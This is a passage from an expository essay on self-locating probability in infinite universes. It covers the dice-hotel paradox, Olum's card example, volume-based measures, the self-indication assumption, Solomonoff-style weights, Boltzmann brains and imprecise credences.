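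Betting doesn't settle the matter, because whether a buyer seems to be winning or losing depends on the order of the sales. Suppose every guest sells, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if that guest rolled a six. A buyer who goes from one pair of rooms to the next pays 40 cents per pair and collects $1. A buyer who makes the same purchases in the order of the original queue pays $1,200 to the first 6,000 guests and collects about $1,000.

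The answer 1/2 makes the neighbours agree, but it depends on how the porters assign the rooms. They could instead have filled two rooms with sixes for every room without one, and the same reasoning would give 2/3. Other arrangements could produce any fraction between 0 and 1. If the porters announced their plan before you rolled, you would already know that you were going to change your mind without learning anything about your die.

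Pruss adds that betting on this answer loses money. Suppose the experiment is repeated many times, and each time Jennifer's room comes up you accept a bet that wins $1.01 if she rolled a six and loses $1.00 if she did not. The bet looks favourable if a six is as likely as not, but in six such bets you should expect to win once and lose five times, a total loss of $3.99.

### No rule satisfies both neighbours and memory

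Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, constructs a similar conflict without dice, so it can't be settled by insisting on the known chance of a die. Every hour, a machine creates three people in a shared apartment, one with a blue card in their pocket and two with red cards. They can talk to one another and know that exactly one of them has the blue card, so each should assign probability 1/3 to having it. Later the machine silently moves their bedrooms into two-room apartments, each with one blue card and one red card. There are enough blue cards because the machine pairs the two red-card holders from hour N with the blue-card holders from hours 2N − 1 and 2N. Each person should now assign probability 1/2 to having the blue card.

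Olum assumes that probabilities should not change without new information, and that indistinguishable observers who are together should agree. Everyone knew the plan from the start, so no assignment of probabilities can meet both conditions.

Olum illustrates the problem with giving up the condition about new information with a tiger. Exactly one door of your house is unlocked. A cosmological measure now gives a 99% probability that it is the front door, but in ten seconds will give 99% to the back door, although nobody will touch either lock. Suppose the tiger appears one second from now, when either door is a ten-second run away, so that you will arrive just after the switch. You could run to the door you think is unlocked when you set out or to the one you will think is unlocked when you arrive, but Olum calls both answers nonsense.

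In the dice hotel, your probability of a six is 1/6 or 1/2, depending on the condition. Given your place in the queue, whatever it is, the probability is 1/6. Given that you are in room 1 or room 2, or in any other particular pair of rooms, it is 1/2. Rényi's theory allows both, since one person stands at each place and two people live in each pair of rooms. It doesn't supply a probability without either condition, which would again be infinity divided by infinity.

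If you know that you rolled a die, you still have a reason to prefer 1/6. The queue was in place before anyone rolled, but the porters had to look at the dice, which Wenmackers's ban on peeking would forbid. In any order fixed in advance, the share of sixes approaches 1/6 with probability 1.

Pruss (2014), in *Yet yet another probability paradox*, tests this reply by removing the queue. The dice have no natural order, and you don't know which one is yours. Someone shows you the set of dice that landed six. Before the roll, that set and its complement were alike, both infinite, so you had no reason to give 1/6 to one and 5/6 to the other. A commenter answers that you had no idea of the probability before, but that once you learn which dice landed six, you know the set almost certainly has a share of 1/6 in whatever order the dice have, even if you don't know that order. This works only if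 the order had nothing to do with the results, and being told that some order exists doesn't guarantee that.

### Counting observers per volume

For people spread through space, the usual remedy is to count those inside a ball and let its radius grow. The probability that you have some property is then the limit of the share of people in the ball who have it. Dorr and Arntzenius give the example of an infinite plain with black and white houses in a chessboard pattern and one person locked in each. The share of people in black houses tends to 1/2 around every centre, so your probability of finding that your house is black should be 1/2.

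They accept this rule if every bounded region contains finitely many observers, each observer has a finite life, every centre gives the same limit, and there is an upper bound on how far anyone travels. The dice hotel breaks the condition on travel. If the queue and the rooms have the same spacing, the kth person with a six moves from about place 6k to place 2k, a distance that grows without limit. In flat space that isn't expanding, people with bounded lifetimes who can't outrun light could never rearrange themselves this way. Bounded journeys can carry only people near the edge of a ball into or out of it, and these people become a negligible share as the ball grows.

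The rule also assumes that physical distance matters to what you should believe. If someone listed the houses so that every third one was black, relabelling would support a probability of 1/3. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that such a list makes ever larger jumps, while balls are simple, and that reasonable starting beliefs may favour simplicity. They argue that if all relabellings had to preserve probabilities, we would have to be certain that the number of observers is finite. They consider this a decisive reason to reject the requirement, though Norton keeps it.

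Even on a straight road, two simple methods can disagree. Suppose houses stand 100 metres apart to the west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. One method counts the houses in longer and longer stretches of road, extending equally far in both directions. These contain 100 western houses for every eastern one, so your probability of living in the west is 100/101. The other method adds one house at a time on each side and gives 1/2. The rule for balls gives 100/101, which Dorr and Arntzenius consider somewhat dogmatic, since finding yourself in the east doesn't seem like strong evidence that no such road exists.

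Olum accepts using large balls to compare observers within a uniform pocket universe, but an infinite future causes another problem. If such a universe expands forever, random fluctuations can produce infinitely many Boltzmann brains in any region that expands with it. Almost all of these brains have brief lives and bizarre experiences. Ordinary observers appear in the region only for a limited time, so their share of a count over the whole future is zero. Stopping the count earlier requires a cosmological cutoff.

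### Comparing theories with infinitely many observers

In an example from Dorr and Arntzenius, two theories predict different values for a physical constant. If the first is true, 1 in 20 experimenters will measure 34.31; if the second is true, only 1 in 1,000 will. If you measure 34.31, the odds of the first theory against the second should rise by a factor of 50. But in an infinite universe, both theories imply that infinitely many people get this result, so the fact that someone got it favours neither. We can recover the factor of 50 by comparing the share of experimenters, counted by volume, who measure 34.31 under each theory, provided that this share is well defined.

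The self-indication assumption requires more than shares, because it weights each possible world by the number of observers who might be you. In an example of Bostrom's, a machine creates one person in cell 1 if a fair coin lands tails, and a hundred people in cells 1 to 100 if it lands heads. If you are one of these people and don't know your cell, the self-sampling assumption gives heads a probability of 1/2, and the self-indication assumption gives it 100/101. Learning that you are in cell 1 lowers the first probability to 1/101 and the second to 1/2.

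If two theories each predict infinitely many people like you, the ratio between those numbers is undefined. *Breaking The Fourth Wall*, an essay that defends the self-indication assumption, calls this "by far, the best objection" to it and suggests that comparing densities may help, as it does with the odd numbers and the primes. For example, if one theory predicts a civilisation in every thousandth galaxy and another predicts one in every millionth, the first could get a thousand times the weight.

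This changes the assumption as well as extending it. If one finite universe has twice the volume of another but the same density of observers, it has twice as many observers, so the original assumption favours it by two to one, while a density rule treats the two equally. The result also depends on the unit used, because if galaxies are ten times as tightly packed under one theory as under another, switching from observers per galaxy to observers per cubic light year changes the comparison by a factor of ten. And the essay's example has uncountably many people, too many for each to occupy a separate region of ordinary space.

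The assumption can fail even if every possible universe is finite. Suppose the universe contains 2 copies of you with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Weighting each possibility by its number of copies gives them all a weight of 1, which turns an ordinary, countably additive distribution into a fair lottery over the natural numbers.

Azhar and colleagues also weight the possible universes within a theory by the number of matching observers, so their rule has the same problem in this case. They set the measure problem aside and expect their method to apply to infinite universes once someone solves it. But their argument from correct predictions also depends on solving the measure problem. If everyone in the dice hotel guesses that they didn't roll a six, the fraction who are right is 5/6 when counted in queue order but only 1/2 when counted in room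 order.

Dorr and Arntzenius reject the extra weight for large populations for another reason. In a universe of fixed size, this weight would make us confident that intelligent life evolves easily, before any astronomer had looked for it. They think that confidence is excessive, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life.

### Averaging the simple measures

Dorr and Arntzenius don't require starting beliefs to match any single proportion. Where several simple methods give different answers, they take a weighted average:

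P(I have property F) = w₁μ₁(F) + w₂μ₂(F) + …

Each μ is a method of assigning probabilities. The weights w add up to 1, and simpler methods generally get more weight. On the uneven road, equal weights for the two methods give the west a probability of about 0.75. The east has probability 1/101 by distance and 1/2 by houses, so if you then find that you live there, the weight of the distance method falls from 50% to about 2%.

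Cosmologists do much the same when they drop a measure with a severe youngness bias but keep the theory of inflation. Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that having several measures is no reason to disbelieve in an infinite universe. Our evidence counts heavily against a theory only if every simple measure makes that evidence extremely improbable.

One drawback is that nothing fixes the weights precisely. Dorr and Arntzenius also deny that there is a further fact about which measure nature follows, so the shift from 50% to 2% isn't a discovery about the road. Averaging doesn't remove the older paradoxes either. Limits over growing regions still violate countable additivity, though their framework doesn't require it. In the dice hotel, equal weights for the queue and the rooms give each guest a 1/3 chance of a six, so two neighbours still disagree about which of them has it.

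### Unequal weights for each observer

Anyone who wants to keep countable additivity must treat some observers as more probable than others, even if their evidence is identical. One systematic way to do this is based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express. Each observer gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that picks out that observer from a full description of the world. The weights have a finite total as long as no program is the beginning of another, so dividing by that total gives ordinary probabilities.

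Morgan's beliefs would then avoid her paradoxes but be far from fair. A serial number of 100 random digits takes about 332 bits to specify, while a program for 10¹⁰⁰ might need only a few dozen. The duplicate numbered 10¹⁰⁰ would then be more than 2²⁵⁰ times as probable as the one with the random number, although neither could tell any difference between their situations. As with every countably additive distribution, some finite group of duplicates would also hold 99% of the probability.

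The weights depend on the programming language too. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so nobody could calculate the weights exactly.

Giving the guests in the dice hotel unequal weights still requires choosing an order. If rooms 1, 2, 3, … get weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, the even rooms hold 1/3 of the total weight. If places in the queue get these weights instead, the probability of a six is 1/6. A program could find a guest by room number or by place in the queue, so the answer would depend on which is shorter to express.

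Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider unequal weights for a different reason. If physics predicts that most observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, and you give equal credence to being each of those observers, you must either reject that physics or conclude that you are probably hallucinating on a massive scale. They examine a bias that assigns less credence to being an observer whose experiences are massively deceptive, and find that it conflicts with known chances.

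In their example, one undeceived person lives on Monday. A fair coin toss that night decides whether a deceived person (heads) or another undeceived person (tails) lives on Tuesday. If a deceived person gets a tenth of the usual weight, the starting probability of heads must be 1.1/3.1, or about 35%, for the person on Monday to give the toss even odds. With a starting probability of 50%, the person on Monday would be 65% confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads.

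Dogramaci and colleagues restrict their argument to finite populations. They note that the sceptical conclusion might not follow at all if there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. Discounting the brains by a fixed factor wouldn't settle that case, because a tenth of infinitely many brains is still infinitely many.

### Ranges of probability, or none

Weatherson thinks Elga mistakes uncertainty for risk. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability, but not knowing who you are gives you no such reason. Weatherson represents this ignorance by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. In the dice hotel, the probability of a six might take every value from 1/6 to 1/2 across the set.

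So your probability of having rolled a six changes from a definite 1/6 to a vague one when you learn about the rooms, and Weatherson argues that such changes can be reasonable. Suppose Jane knows that Mack rolled a die to decide which of six horses to back, and she knows nothing about the horses. Then she hears that Mack's horse won. She now knows that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she is as uncertain about the die as about the race. Likewise, you rolled a six if and only if your room number is even, and you have no definite probability for that. Pruss objects that there is no good moment for the change, because you could have known from the start that someone could house the guests this way.

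Weatherson also wants the set to treat similar observers alike, so that swapping observers turns each function in the set into one that is also in the set. A set can therefore be independent of labels even if none of its members is. But if this symmetry covers infinite groups of observers, the range of probabilities becomes useless. Divide the rooms into a thousand infinite groups. Any probability function gives at least one group a probability of 1/1,000 or less, and some relabelling exchanges that group with the even rooms. The set must therefore contain a function that gives a six a probability of 1/1,000 or less, and a similar argument gives one that makes it at least 999/1,000. Using more groups extends the range to everything between 0 and 1. The probability of measuring 34.31 would spread in the same way, so the measurement could no longer favour either theory.

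One can also refuse to assign any probability. *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that reason alone requires indifference between observers, and argues that this may undermine some reasoning about multiverses and Boltzmann brains. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which equally natural ways of choosing a random chord of a circle give different probabilities that the chord is longer than a given length.

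However, anyone who refuses to assign probabilities has to say when the refusal applies. If it applies as soon as you learn that infinitely many people are rolling dice, then in an infinite universe no one could give an ordinary die a 1/6 chance of landing six. You could instead keep the 1/6 for the die in your hand, whose chance doesn't depend on how many other dice there are, and refuse only questions about which observer you are. That preserves everyday probabilities, but a measurement of 34.31 would no longer favor one theory about the constant over the other by a factor of 50, since both imply that somebody measures that value.
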